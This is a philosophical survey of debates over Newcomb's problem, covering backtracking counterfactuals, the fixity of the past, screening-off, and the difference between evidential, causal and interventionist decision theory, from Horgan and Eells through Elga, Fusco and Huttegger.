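Horgan's defence needs more than the claim that backtracking counterfactuals make sense. Someone who has quarrelled with Jack and is deciding whether to ask him for help would be foolish to reason that, if he asked, there would have been no quarrel. Ordinary English can't settle the matter either. *Two-boxing is irrational*, an essay that defends one-boxing in another way, describes a person obsessed with getting eight hours' sleep, who can truly say that if he had got up two hours earlier, he would have gone to bed two hours earlier. But the essay grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that the conditionals in their theory do not backtrack.

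Horgan argued on practical grounds that worlds in which the predictor is wrong should not influence the chooser's decision, because she is virtually certain that the actual world is one in which it is right. This reasoning requires that her certainty not depend on what she expects to choose. A driver may be almost certain that she will get home safely, but she can't hold this fixed while considering whether to close her eyes, because her confidence depends on expecting to keep them open. Horgan's chooser, however, is confident that the prediction matches her choice without having any idea whether she will take one box or two. Horgan thought that defenders of the standard resolution had no comparable argument, since they could only repeat the two-part premise, which is true only if one has already adopted the standard resolution.

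Levi objected that Horgan had confused the predictor's record among its predictions with its record among choosers. In 1985 Horgan replied that he took the problem to include a good record among choosers too, and that the chooser knows of it, and he was content to stipulate both. Campbell then complained that a problem with so much built in can no longer test a principle of choice, since people's verdicts would just reflect the principles they already held. But, as Craig notes, the stipulations don't decide between the readings. CDT still recommends taking both boxes when they are in place.

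Ellery Eells made a more serious objection, that Horgan's argument was circular. Horgan had said that the chooser's certainty was independent of what she believed she would do. Eells took this to mean that the prediction would still be right if she did something else. That is true only if counterfactuals backtrack, which Horgan was supposed to be defending. On the standard resolution, a correct prediction would have been wrong if she had chosen differently.

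Horgan replied that he had meant the grounds of her belief. Nothing in the premises from which she infers a match concerns how likely she is to take either option. A little arithmetic supports him. Let x be her probability of taking one box. If the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, her probability of a match is:

0.99 × x + 0.99 × (1 − x) = 0.99

The x drops out, and no counterfactual appears. So the argument is not circular in the way Eells alleged. But it needs the further principle that when the chooser supposes that she acts differently, she may hold fixed whatever she is sure of in this independent way. The two-boxer has no obvious reason to accept this principle.

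Eells proposed that when someone supposes a different act, the only differences from the actual world should be causal results of that act. The contents of the box then stay the same, which favours two-boxing. Horgan answered that this was just another proposal about how to read the conditional, with no independent reason to accept it. Craig agreed, and asked why the past could not depend on an act in some non-causal way.

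### The stalemate

By 1985 Horgan had concluded that the dispute was a "hopeless stalemate". He had challenged two-boxers to justify the standard resolution without counterfactuals, and he now saw that they could consistently decline. A two-boxer can cite her two-part premise, admit that relying on it amounts to holding that one ought to take both boxes, and say that she believes both. Her position may not persuade anyone else, but it is coherent.

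Craig thought this conceded too much. The question is how to read counterfactuals when making a decision, so it seems reasonable to require an answer that doesn't already assume one reading. He added that anyone who rejects this requirement may end up with a principle that is disastrous for her.

Horgan had supplied a case of such a disaster. A hungry prisoner is due to be executed the next day and is completely certain that the predictor has foreseen his choice. One box contains a delicious meal. The other contains a note that will free him if the predictor foresaw that he would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. If he takes both boxes, he does so knowing that he will be executed. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would reluctantly take one box and then complain about missing the meal.

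They might well do so, but the case doesn't break the stalemate. It is Newcomb's problem with higher stakes, so objecting that two-boxers die is like objecting that they end up poor. A two-boxer will answer that the note was either in the box or not, and that leaving the meal would not have put it there. Craig's requirement isn't neutral either. If the reason for taking both boxes is a fact about what would happen, forbidding the two-boxer to mention such facts leaves her with very little defence, so Horgan's verdict seems fair.

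### Whether getting more than one would have is a worthwhile aim

*Two-boxing is irrational* argues against two-boxing without disputing the two-boxer's reading of counterfactuals. Suppose she has decided to take both boxes. Her aim must be to get more than she would if she took one box. It can't be to get the most money she can expect, since she expects only $1,000 and thinks that if she takes one box she will almost certainly get a million. The essay argues that an aim that can only be stated with a subjunctive can justify an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it yields another aim that can be stated without one.

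The essay illustrates this with a man obsessed with doing better than his business rival would do in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly. He believes his rival would make $1 million. His obsession therefore gives him the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the $900,000 option but gives him no reason to prefer one of the other two over the other.

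A two-boxer who has decided to take both boxes believes that the opaque box is empty, so she believes that she would get nothing by taking one box. Her plain aim is therefore to get more than nothing. But she can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, because all her evidence still links one-boxing with the million. Her plain aim thus gives her no reason to prefer both boxes. The one-boxer can say that she aims to have a million dollars and expects to achieve this only by taking one box.

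This is a clever way of asking what an extra $1,000 is worth to someone who thinks she has missed a million. But the two-boxer does seem to have a plain aim, which is to get the $1,000 in the transparent box. The essay accepts a similar aim in a case from David Hume, in which two farmers could save both their harvests by helping each other. Each stays at home because he is sure the other won't help him whatever he does, and the essay accepts that the plain aim of a day's leisure justifies his choice. The two-boxer is sure that the opaque box is empty whatever she does, so she could likewise say that her aim is to get the $1,000.

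The cases differ because taking one box would be evidence of a million, while helping a neighbour would not be evidence of help in return. So the argument depends on letting that evidence count. So does the essay's general account of justification, on which an aim justifies an act if by performing the act "I will make it the case" that the aim is fulfilled. A two-boxer will say that taking one box doesn't make it the case that she has a million, because the predictor has already settled whether she does.

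### Gallow's causal counterfactuals

Two-boxers have meanwhile offered further support for a rule like Eells's. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, starts from a puzzle about determinism that doesn't involve predictors. Suppose the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe together fix every choice. If someone had chosen differently, would a law have been broken, or would the initial conditions have been different? Lewis's standard answer implies a small violation of law, while other philosophers say the initial conditions would have been different. Neither answer looks right, since nobody's choice seems to influence the laws or the initial conditions.

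Gallow's 2021 draft uses bets adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to show that both answers also cause trouble for CDT. In one case, a person is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in a particular condition. Bet A pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. Obviously she should take A. But suppose the initial conditions would have been different if she had chosen differently. If she takes A, she wins $10, but B would have won her $11. If she takes B, she wins $1, but A would have won her nothing. B comes out $1 better whichever she takes, so CDT recommends it, even though she is certain that it pays only $1.

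Gallow's solution is to let a supposed act change only what it causally influences, so the laws and the initial conditions both stay fixed and CDT recommends A. This means giving up a standard principle of counterfactual logic, that if two things would both be true, anything they jointly entail would also be true. The laws and initial conditions jointly entail the choice the person actually made, so under this principle she could not have chosen differently.

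On this account the contents of Newcomb's opaque box stay fixed too, and taking both boxes is better. Lewis defined causation in terms of counterfactuals on the standard resolution, so for him an appeal to causal independence was an appeal to more counterfactuals of the same kind. Gallow instead takes causal influence as given and uses it to explain the counterfactuals. A two-boxer can therefore say why she reads them as she does without assuming any of them, which Horgan said she could not do. She still has to say why a rational choice should depend on causal influence, and Horgan can still disagree with her about that.

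The bets do not refute Horgan either, because he never recommended backtracking everywhere. The bettor is certain of the initial conditions without having any view about which bet she will take, so by Horgan's principle she should hold them fixed and take A. The principle also handles Gallow's example of someone on a rooftop with no safety net. "If I were to jump, there would be a net" may be true of a person with no death wish, but it is a terrible reason to jump. She can see that there is no net, so Horgan would have her hold that fixed too.

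### Act-independent knowledge

In *Newcomb's Problem Revisited* (2015), reprinted with additions in his *Essays on Paradoxes* (2017), Horgan dropped the counterfactuals and kept the idea that had supported them. He defined act-independent knowledge as knowledge that the chooser has without relying on any evidence about which act she will perform. In the limit case, she knows act-independently that she will act as predicted. With a fallible predictor, she knows act-independently that a match is extremely probable. So before she has any idea which act she will perform, she can be sure or nearly sure that she will either take one box and get $1,000,000 or take both and get $1,000. She can then set aside the two outcomes that require a mistaken prediction and choose the better of the remaining two.

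An objection from 2025 is that no one could have this knowledge. On this view, I can know that I will act as predicted only by knowing both what the predictor foresaw and what I will do, or by knowing of a mechanism that links the prediction to the act. The first route relies on knowledge about my act, so the conclusion isn't act-independent. On the second, any mechanism reliable enough would leave me nothing to decide.

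The first part of this seems wrong. People often know that two things match without knowing what either is like. Someone who puts a sealed letter through a reliable scanner can be sure that the copy has the same words as the original before she has read either. A long record of correct predictions can likewise support confidence that the prediction matches the choice, and the calculation above shows that this confidence need not depend on how likely the chooser is to take one box. The second part repeats the claim that a foreseen choice can't be open to reasoning. A good answer to that claim is that the predictor may foresee the reasoning too.

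The objection would succeed if the chooser learned for certain that the predictor had foreseen two-boxing, because her confidence in a match would then just be her confidence that she was going to take both boxes. So act-independent knowledge requires some ignorance about what the predictor found. Most versions of Newcomb's problem leave the chooser with that ignorance, though it isn't essential to the problem.

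Horgan did not claim that this knowledge settles the matter. He thought a chooser may rationally disregard the possibility of a mistake, but he could not show that she must. At the end of his discussion in *Essays on Paradoxes*, he calls Newcomb's problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason". This is a stronger verdict than a stalemate, in which one side may be right but unable to prove it. Horgan now held that expected utility and dominance are both genuine parts of practical rationality and that they conflict in Newcomb's problem.

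A causal decision theorist can avoid the antinomy, because her version of expected utility agrees with dominance. For her, the two conflict only if expected utility must be calculated with the probabilities Horgan prefers, so the verdict assumes that there is some independent reason to use those probabilities.

Horgan continued to take one box because of how he expected to feel. He would rather regret leaving $1,000 behind than regret being the kind of person for whom the predictor leaves the box empty. Here he is again comparing a one-boxer who has found the million with a two-boxer who has missed it, so this is not an independent reason.

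### The smoking lesion again

If Horgan's reasoning is to improve on EDT, it should let people smoke in the imaginary world where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose that 99% of smokers and 1% of abstainers have the lesion. As before, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, against 1% of those without it. The chooser can then be 99% confident that her act will match her arteries, meaning that she will either smoke and have the lesion or abstain and lack it. Her confidence does not depend on whether she expects to smoke. So by Horgan's principle she should hold the match fixed:

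U(abstaining) = (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01) × $1,000,000 = $980,200

U(smoking) = (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $20,800

She should abstain. EDT gives the same values, as it did in Newcomb's problem. Horgan's reading and EDT give different values only when the match is more reliable for one act than for the other. The chooser's confidence in a match then depends on how likely she is to perform each act, and Horgan's condition is not met.

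Horgan could reply that a smoker who feels the craving already knows that she probably has the lesion. Her confidence in a match then depends on whether she expects to give in, so she is not entitled to hold it fixed, and she can smoke. But this is a form of the tickle defence and has the same drawback, that a chooser who can feel the predisposition the predictor detected would have to take both boxes.

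His 1981 article suggests another possible difference. Horgan argued that when the chooser is certain that the predictor is right, the contents of the box follow logically from her act and the fact that the prediction is correct, and that this dependence matters at least as much as causal independence. But if all smokers and no abstainers had the lesion, the state of her arteries would follow just as logically from her act and that fact. Horgan's principle uses only how reliably the act matches the prediction or the lesion, so it can't distinguish a lesion that produces a craving from a predictor that has worked through the chooser's reasoning, a difference FDT would later rely on.

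## 1974 to 1998: whether the chooser is able to falsify the prediction

Horgan's principle lets the chooser hold fixed that the prediction matches her act. A two-boxer may ask what would stop the chooser from acting against the prediction. Suppose the predictor is certain to be right and has filled the opaque box because it predicted that she would take only that box. The other box is still within her reach. If she can take it as well, she can apparently make the prediction false, and if she can't, there is little point in advising her to take both.

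"The chooser can take both boxes" may mean only that taking both is one of her options, or it may mean that she can take both when the predictor has foreseen one-boxing and the million is in the box. She can falsify the prediction only if the claim is true in the second sense. The second sense follows from the first only if we assume the fixity of the past, the principle that whatever a person can do, she can do given the actual past.

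The prediction is also hidden from the chooser, so she can't set out to falsify it. Craig quotes Isaac Asimov, who said he would take both boxes as "a vote, however futile, for free will". Asimov expected to find the opaque box empty, which would mean that God had foreseen his choice.

### Schlesinger's well-wisher

George Schlesinger argued in 1974 that free choices are inherently unpredictable. According to Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, he thought that one-boxing could be taken to imply backward causation, which would put free will in doubt. His case for taking both boxes developed a detail in Nozick's essay, an onlooker who can see what is in the opaque box. It runs as follows:

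1. A friend sees inside both boxes and always advises the chooser to do what is in her best interests.
2. If the opaque box is full, the friend wants her to take both. If it is empty, the friend also wants her to take both.
3. If one-boxing were in her best interests, it would be against her interests to follow this advice.
4. It would then be against her interests to do what is in her interests, which is a contradiction.

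The friend doesn't have to speak, since the chooser knows what the advice would be. Schlesinger added that the predictor, who also knows what is in the box, would have to admit that the chooser would lose nothing by taking both boxes.

Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, used the contradiction to argue against the story itself. A player could really face two boxes, but the claim that the predictor is virtually infallible is only an inference from past successes. Schlesinger rejected that claim and held that no evidence could ever establish a predictor's skill.

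The friend makes the dominance argument vivid, but a two-boxer can agree with the friend without finding a contradiction in the story. She thinks that taking both boxes is in the chooser's interests and that people who do so usually end up with $1,000. These beliefs conflict only if acting in one's interests means doing what successful people do, which she denies. EDT and the dominance argument also disagree once the predictor's reliability exceeds 50.05%, so Schlesinger would have to hold that nobody can predict these choices even 51% of the time. Someone could probably do better than that by asking choosers what they thought of Lewis's work.

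Craig replies that the friend is relying on the standard resolution. A better-informed friend who saw the million would be glad that the chooser was about to take one box, and one who saw an empty box would be sorry that she was about to take both. Neither would have reason to hope for a particular choice, since the contents of the box show what she will do. Craig applies this also to a chooser who can see the million herself. If she were to take both boxes, he says, the money would turn out to have been a hallucination or otherwise unreal. This is hard to accept if she could count the banknotes. It is more plausible that an infallible predictor would never leave a visible million for someone inclined to take both boxes.

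### Locke on the unalterable prediction

In *How to Make a Newcomb Choice* (1978), Don Locke accepted that the predictor is infallible and questioned whether the chooser is free. His argument, which Craig quotes, is that once the predictor has made one prediction, it can no longer make the other, and if it is absolutely infallible, the choice can't differ from the prediction. Locke concluded that the chooser can't choose otherwise, in the same sense that the predictor can't now make a different prediction.

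Craig answers that if God foresees the chooser's decision, it follows only that she will not choose otherwise, not that she could not. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from infallibility alone, because "necessarily, whatever God foresees happens" does not mean that whatever God foresees happens necessarily. But Locke also assumes that the prediction is unalterable. If nothing she can do would make the prediction different, and her choice must match it, then she can't make her choice different either. To resist this, Craig has to deny that God's past belief is fixed in the relevant sense. He does so by holding that if she chose otherwise, God would have believed otherwise. His defence of her freedom therefore depends on the same backtracking conditional as his case for one-boxing.

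Ahern found it implausible that anyone has control over God's past beliefs without backward causation, and equally implausible that an otherwise free act stops being free just because someone has foreseen it. Yet he thought that rejecting either claim meant accepting the other.

Locke was more cautious about a predictor who has simply been right every time. He wrote that such a record gives the chooser every reason to think that she has no choice, or that any freedom she has "is a freedom I am unlikely to exercise". The second possibility is much more plausible, since a regular customer can still order a different dish even if the waiter has never been wrong about her order.

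### Horgan's two arguments from power

Horgan set out both sides of this dispute in 1985, for a chooser who is completely certain that the predictor is right. Both sides can accept that she should consider only outcomes within her power, but they disagree about which outcomes those are.

| | Two-boxer's argument | One-boxer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Fact held fixed | What is in the opaque box | The match between prediction and act |
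| Within her power | If the box is full, $1,001,000 by taking both or $1,000,000 by taking one; if it is empty, $1,000 by taking both or $0 by taking one | $1,000 by taking both or $1,000,000 by taking one |
| Beyond her power | Changing what is in the box | Making the prediction false |
| Recommendation | Both boxes | One box |

Horgan's one-boxer reasons that the chooser will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. In Horgan's later term, the chooser knows this act-independently. The one-boxer concludes that the chooser lacks the power to falsify the prediction. She can still take one box or both, so she has the power to get $1,000,000 or $1,000.

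The inference from what the chooser knows to what she is unable to do is doubtful. Even if she knows, independently of how she acts, that the prediction will match her choice, it does not follow that she is unable to do anything that would make the prediction false.

The two-boxer makes a similar leap. Given that the box is full and that the chooser can take both boxes, he infers that she can take both with the million inside. This assumes that her ability to take both does not depend on the predictor having foreseen it. Horgan saw no neutral way to decide between the two arguments and called this dispute a stalemate too.

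### Fischer's argument from the fixed past

John Martin Fischer thought that the fixity of the past could break the stalemate without settling how to read counterfactuals. In his reply to Carlson, *Newcomb's problem* (2001), he restates an argument from his book *The Metaphysics of Free Will* (1994). It concerns a predictor who is never in fact wrong but could be:

1. A person can bring about only those possible worlds that extend the actual past.
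2. Only reasons that hold in these accessible worlds matter to her decision.
3. If the predictor filled the box, it is full in every accessible world, and she gets $1,000 more in the one where she takes both.
4. If the predictor left it empty, it is empty in every accessible world, and again she gets $1,000 more by taking both.
5. So she should take both boxes.

The argument contains no claim about what would happen if she chose differently. Fischer therefore thinks a two-boxer can grant Horgan's backtracking conditionals.

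Carlson replied in 1998 that these claims are inconsistent. Suppose the chooser can take one box, which would be full if she did, and can also take both, in which case that box would be empty. Then she can bring about a world where it is full and can also bring about a world where it is empty. But Fischer's first premise allows her access to only one of these kinds of world. Carlson also argued that any world would be accessible if it were actual, so a world with a full box would be accessible if the chooser took one box, and a world with an empty box would be accessible if she took both. To reconcile this with a fixed past, Carlson thought, Fischer would have to say that which worlds are accessible depends on what the chooser does, which Carlson found very implausible.

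Fischer rejects the inference in both arguments. He imagines a man whose childhood trauma left him so afraid of snakes that he can't choose to pick one up. If the man were to pick up a snake, the trauma would never have happened. But this doesn't give him access to a world without the trauma. We evaluate the conditional at the closest worlds in which he picks up a snake, but he has access only to worlds that share his actual past. For the same reason, Fischer says, a world that would be accessible to the chooser if she chose differently need not be accessible to her now.

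The snake is a poor counterexample, because the man can't pick it up. Carlson's principle applies only to options that a person has, and everyone in this dispute allows that the chooser can take one box or both. Fischer's distinction between what the chooser can bring about and what would happen is consistent, but he runs into trouble when he uses it to give advice. Suppose the box is full and the backtracking conditionals are true. According to Fischer, she can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. But if she did take both, she would get $1,000. Similarly, a darts player may be able to hit the bullseye with her weaker hand and know that she would miss if she used it. If she has money on the throw, she should choose which hand to use by what would happen.

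The dispute therefore depends on Fischer's second premise, that only accessible worlds provide reasons. Someone who decides by backtracking conditionals has no cause to accept it. Fischer supports the picture of a fixed past with the example that nobody can now bring about a world in which John F. Kennedy was not shot in 1963. But someone deciding today already knows that Kennedy was shot, and that may be reason enough to ignore such worlds. Newcomb's chooser does not know what is in the box. Penelope Mackie's *Ability, relevant possibilities, and the fixity of the past* (2021) criticises Fischer's wider attempt to use practical reasoning to support the fixity of the past. Mackie suspects that he uses "accessible" in two senses, and argues that even if he doesn't, a separate principle about knowledge defeats his argument.

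### When the predictor could be wrong

In *Critical Notice*, Fischer (2001) gives different advice about a predictor who could not be wrong. He calls a predictor inerrant if it is always right in fact, and infallible if it is wrong in no possible world. The dominance argument fails against an infallible predictor, because the chooser can only take one box if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and can only take both if it foresaw two-boxing. She doesn't know which it foresaw, but she would be much better off in the world where she takes one box, so Fischer concludes that one-boxing is the rational choice.

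Jordan Howard Sobel, a two-boxer, found it strange to recommend a choice to someone who has none. He argued that a man who knows that one of two doors is sealed can't deliberate about which to leave by, and can only wonder which one will open and hope for the better prize. Fischer answered that making a choice is different from having one, and that the man can consider which door he has more reason to choose without knowing whether it opens.

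Sobel also objected that, by Fischer's principles, whatever the chooser does against an infallible predictor must be rational, since it is the only thing she could do. This objection is harder to answer. Fischer points out that no dominance argument rules out one-boxing and that the chooser doesn't know she can't one-box. But if the predictor foresaw two-boxing, the million exists only in a world she can't reach, and Fischer had said that such worlds don't provide reasons.

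The division between inerrant and infallible predictors would also be awkward to use, because no record of success could show which kind she faced. Suppose she gives probability m to the predictor's being infallible and weighs Fischer's two pieces of advice accordingly. Taking one box gains her $999,000 if it is infallible and costs her $1,000 if it isn't:

$999,000 × m > $1,000 × (1 − m)

This holds whenever m is above 0.001. Fischer does not propose this calculation, but on these figures a slight suspicion of infallibility would make the chooser take one box.

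With the usual 99% predictor, one chooser in a hundred falsifies the prediction. Locke's argument from infallibility no longer applies, and the one-boxer can conclude only that she probably won't surprise the predictor, not that she is unable to. Schlesinger's friend, seeing a full box, can sensibly hope that this chooser will be the exception. We can't tell from the record whether all the choosers could have surprised the predictor or only the few who did.

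### Elga's dilemma under determinism

The problem also arises without a predictor if the laws of nature are deterministic. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) describes a person who thinks a certain deterministic theory, D, is probably true. In the first of two cases, she bets on whether D is true by raising her hand to endorse it or keeping her hand down to deny it, and she cares only about being right. She is sure her choice doesn't influence the laws, so it seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

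In the second case, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize M if H is true and a small bonus T if she keeps her hand down. She can't influence the state of the world in 1900, so by the dominance argument she should keep her hand down. The truth of H corresponds to a full box, and the laws guarantee that it matches her act, as an infallible predictor would.

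Elga proves that no theory in a very broad class can give both pieces of advice. These theories calculate an act's expected value using probabilities adjusted on the supposition that the act is performed. The class includes EDT, Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, and Lewis's version. The table shows the probabilities after each supposition.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
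| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because D and H together entail that she raises her hand, while if D is true and H false, she doesn't raise it. To recommend raising her hand in the first case, a theory needs a > d + f. In the second, raising it is worth M × (a + b) and keeping it down is worth M × d + T. If a + b were even slightly greater than d, a large enough prize would outweigh the bonus. So to recommend keeping her hand down whatever the prize, the theory needs a + b ≤ d. Putting these together gives:

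a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a

The chooser cannot suppose a different act while holding both the past and the laws fixed, so she has to let one of them vary. Similarly, one of Horgan's two arguments lets the match between the act and the prediction vary, and the other lets the box's contents vary.

Elga lists several ways out. One could say that the chooser does influence the laws, or that at least one of the cases isn't a genuine decision. One could let the past vary with her act and accept one-boxing in the second case. Boris Kment has proposed, roughly, valuing each option on the assumption that it is compatible with every truth outside the chooser's influence. This rule would also recommend one-boxing against Fischer's infallible predictor, because one-boxing is compatible with the box's contents only if the box is full. Or one could give up the broad family of theories, as Gallow does with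 his causal counterfactuals.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) argues that a causal theorist can keep both recommendations. Elga's proof uses the same initial probabilities in both cases, but as a person deliberates, she becomes more confident about what she will do and therefore about what a predictor foresaw. In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus, and she is initially 75% confident that a predictor foresaw her staying.

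In one problem, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw her staying, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw her going. Staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. On Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, she leans towards staying, becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw it, and ends up certain that she will stay. In the other problem, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it foresaw her staying, and $5 is in Secaucus either way. Going is worth $5 more whatever the prediction, so she goes. She begins with the same probabilities in both problems but ends with different ones. If she faced both at once, the combined payoffs would form a third problem in which neither act dominates.

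Fusco is right that a single starting point can lead to different acts, but the New Jersey cases include possibilities that Elga's table excludes. The woman could go to Secaucus after the predictor predicted that she would stay, and the calculations include this mismatch. In Elga's cases the corresponding mismatches have probability zero. If they stay at zero, and if supposing that the agent performs an act does not change the probability of H, then a + b = d. Raising a hand is then never the better option in the bet on the laws, whatever probabilities the agent reaches by deliberating.

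Fusco also favours a freer form of deliberation than Skyrms's, in which a person may temporarily accept a lower expected value to settle on something better. In the bet on the laws, someone certain that she will raise her hand can expect to win if D is true, which she thinks likely, while someone certain that she will keep it down can expect to lose. But a one-boxer can make the same comparison between being certain of one-boxing and of two-boxing. CDT rejects the one-boxer's comparison because even a chooser certain that she will take one box would calculate that taking both is worth $1,000 more. If Elga's zeros stand and the past is held fixed, someone certain that she will raise her hand faces a similar difficulty, because she would calculate that keeping it down is worth at least as much.

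## 1982 to 1994: where the decision belongs in a causal model

The arguments about the fixed past start from the premise that the act and the prediction match. In the usual causal graph, they match because they have a common cause, the chooser's predisposition. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, bases this on Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, something else causes both. Eells asked how this common cause affects the act, and his answer led him to conclude that even an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes.

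### Eells's screening-off argument

In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. He also assumed that the chooser believes this about herself. Spohn drew the resulting causal graph with arrows from an unknown factor X to the prediction and to the chooser's decision, and an arrow from the decision to the act. Most drawings of Newcomb's problem have a single node for the decision and the act, but Spohn's has an action node for what the chooser physically does and a decision node for the state of belief, desire and intention that causes it.

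The argument then runs as follows:

1. X influences the act only through the chooser's beliefs and desires.
2. If she already knows her beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about X from the act.
3. The act is evidence about the prediction only because it is evidence about X, so she learns nothing more about the prediction either.
4. Her probability that the opaque box is full is therefore the same whichever act she supposes.
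5. EDT then values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one.

Philosophers say that the chooser's beliefs and desires "screen off" the act from the prediction. Suppose that 10,000 people have motives that favour one-boxing and another 10,000 have motives that favour two-boxing. The predictor fills the box for 99% of the first group and 1% of the second. In each group, 100 people slip and do the opposite of what they intended, and their slips are unrelated to the prediction. Altogether, 10,000 people take one box, and 9,802 of them find the million. Of the 10,000 who take both, 198 find it. The act is strong evidence about the box for anyone who knows nothing else about the chooser.

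But within the first group, 99% of the boxes are full, both among those who slipped and among those who didn't. In the second group, 1% are full in both cases. Once a chooser knows her group, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under EDT, as it is under CDT.

Eells called this kind of self-knowledge a metatickle. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that a metatickle is knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires, so it need not be a felt craving like the smoker's in the tickle defence.

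### Whether the chooser can know her motives

Lewis accepted that, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Such a person may be unable to tell how strong her desires are, or something besides her beliefs and desires may influence what she does.

Bas van Fraassen proposed a predictor who foresees both what the chooser will decide and whether she will carry it out. In the example above, this predictor would leave the box empty for the 100 people in the first group who take both boxes by mistake, so the act would again be evidence about the box, even for someone who knew her motives. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, reports Eells's reply that this is not a genuine decision problem, because something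 other than deliberation settles the outcome. That reply is plausible for slips of the hand, but less so for a motive the chooser has only half noticed, which may still affect how she weighs her reasons.

It is also unclear which beliefs and desires she needs to know. Someone in the first group who works out that taking both is worth $1,000 more will then want to take both, so the motives she identified are no longer the ones she has. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, held that the relevant motives are those she has at the end of deliberation. Brian Skyrms questioned whether deliberation would lead her to the state Jeffrey and Eells had in mind.

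Let d be how much more probable the chooser thinks a full box is when she supposes that she takes one box than when she supposes that she takes both. EDT favours one-boxing when d is above 0.001. In Skyrms's model, she grows more confident of whichever act currently looks better, and d shrinks towards zero as she approaches certainty about either act. If she starts out undecided, d is large and she leans towards one-boxing. As she grows surer of one-boxing, d falls to 0.001, where the acts are tied and she stops, almost certain that she will take one box. If she became any surer, two-boxing would look better and she would drift back. She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she starts out close to certain of it.

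Eells answered that a chooser who feels some urgency would not stay undecided. Huttegger objects that EDT does not include a preference for quick decisions, so Eells's answer amounts to a new theory. Huttegger instead drops the assumption that the chooser must become certain of an act to learn about her motives. A tie gives her no reason to stop deliberating while her act is still correlated with the prediction, so in Huttegger's model d keeps shrinking even when the acts are tied. She may lean towards one box at first, but once d falls below 0.001 two-boxing ranks higher, and she ends up certain that she will take both.

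This is a good answer to Skyrms, but it relies on d continuing to shrink. Huttegger grants that it may not, since the chooser may believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. With the usual payoffs, a hidden influence that kept d at 0.002 would make EDT recommend one box. Huttegger says a chooser who believes in such an influence does not see herself as acting with "integrity", which requires her choice to depend only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. Huttegger also thinks a comparison of EDT and CDT should use agents who can follow each theory fully, which would exclude Lewis's partly rational agent. That seems reasonable when comparing ideals. But someone who faces a predictor with a 99% record has good reason to suspect that it has noticed something about her that she has missed, and the two theories still recommend different choices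 to her.

### Two ways to suppose an act

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), the philosopher Clark Glymour and his student Christopher Meek found a way to remove the correlation without requiring self-knowledge. They distinguished supposing that an event happens from supposing that someone acts to bring it about, just as seeing a barometer's needle fall differs from pushing it down.

Glymour and Meek represent an intervention as an extra node with an arrow to the act and no arrows from the rest of the graph. They then apply the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything it does not influence, given its direct causes. The intervention has no direct causes in the graph and does not influence the prediction, so the two are independent. Supposing that the chooser intervenes to take one box therefore does not change her probability of a full box, q.

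| What the chooser supposes | Probability of a full box | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, as an ordinary effect of earlier causes | 0.99 if one box, 0.01 if both | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| An intervention that produces the act | q in either case | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The second row gives the same values as CDT, but both rows use EDT's formula. On this account, one-boxers and two-boxers can share a principle of choice and disagree only about what kind of event a choice is. Glymour and Meek thought the right advice depends on what the chooser believes about the causes of her act, and they sided with neither camp.

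This appeals to the two-boxer because she no longer has to defend choosing an option that she expects to leave her poorer. She expects to do better by *intervening* to take both boxes than by intervening to take one. But she has to explain why someone the predictor can read so well should think of herself as intervening.

### When a choice is an intervention

In ordinary English, anyone who makes up her mind and acts has intervened. The technical sense is stricter, as Schwarz shows in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* by asking why a fallible predictor makes mistakes. If the chooser's predisposition fully determines her act, and the predictor errs because it has only imperfect information about the predisposition, then the act has no independent cause and she can't intervene on it. She still has to decide, as a robot with a fully determined program would. If the predictor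 errs instead because random electrical fluctuations in her muscles sometimes change what she does, the fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, but she has no control over them.

In Stern's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is wrong only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The chooser can be certain that she isn't intervening, and Stern thinks she should follow evidential decision theory and take one box. Stern gives the same advice when the predictor cannot be wrong. The chooser's fate may be settled, but she doesn't know what it is, and deciding rules out one of the possibilities.

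If she is unsure whether she is intervening, she might average the two rows of the table. Let c be her probability that she is. One-boxing is worth $979,000 more if she isn't intervening and $1,000 less if she is, so it comes out ahead when:

(1 − c) × $979,000 > c × $1,000

This holds for any c below about 99.9%, so a chooser who gave herself even a 1% chance of being an ordinary, predictable person would take one box.

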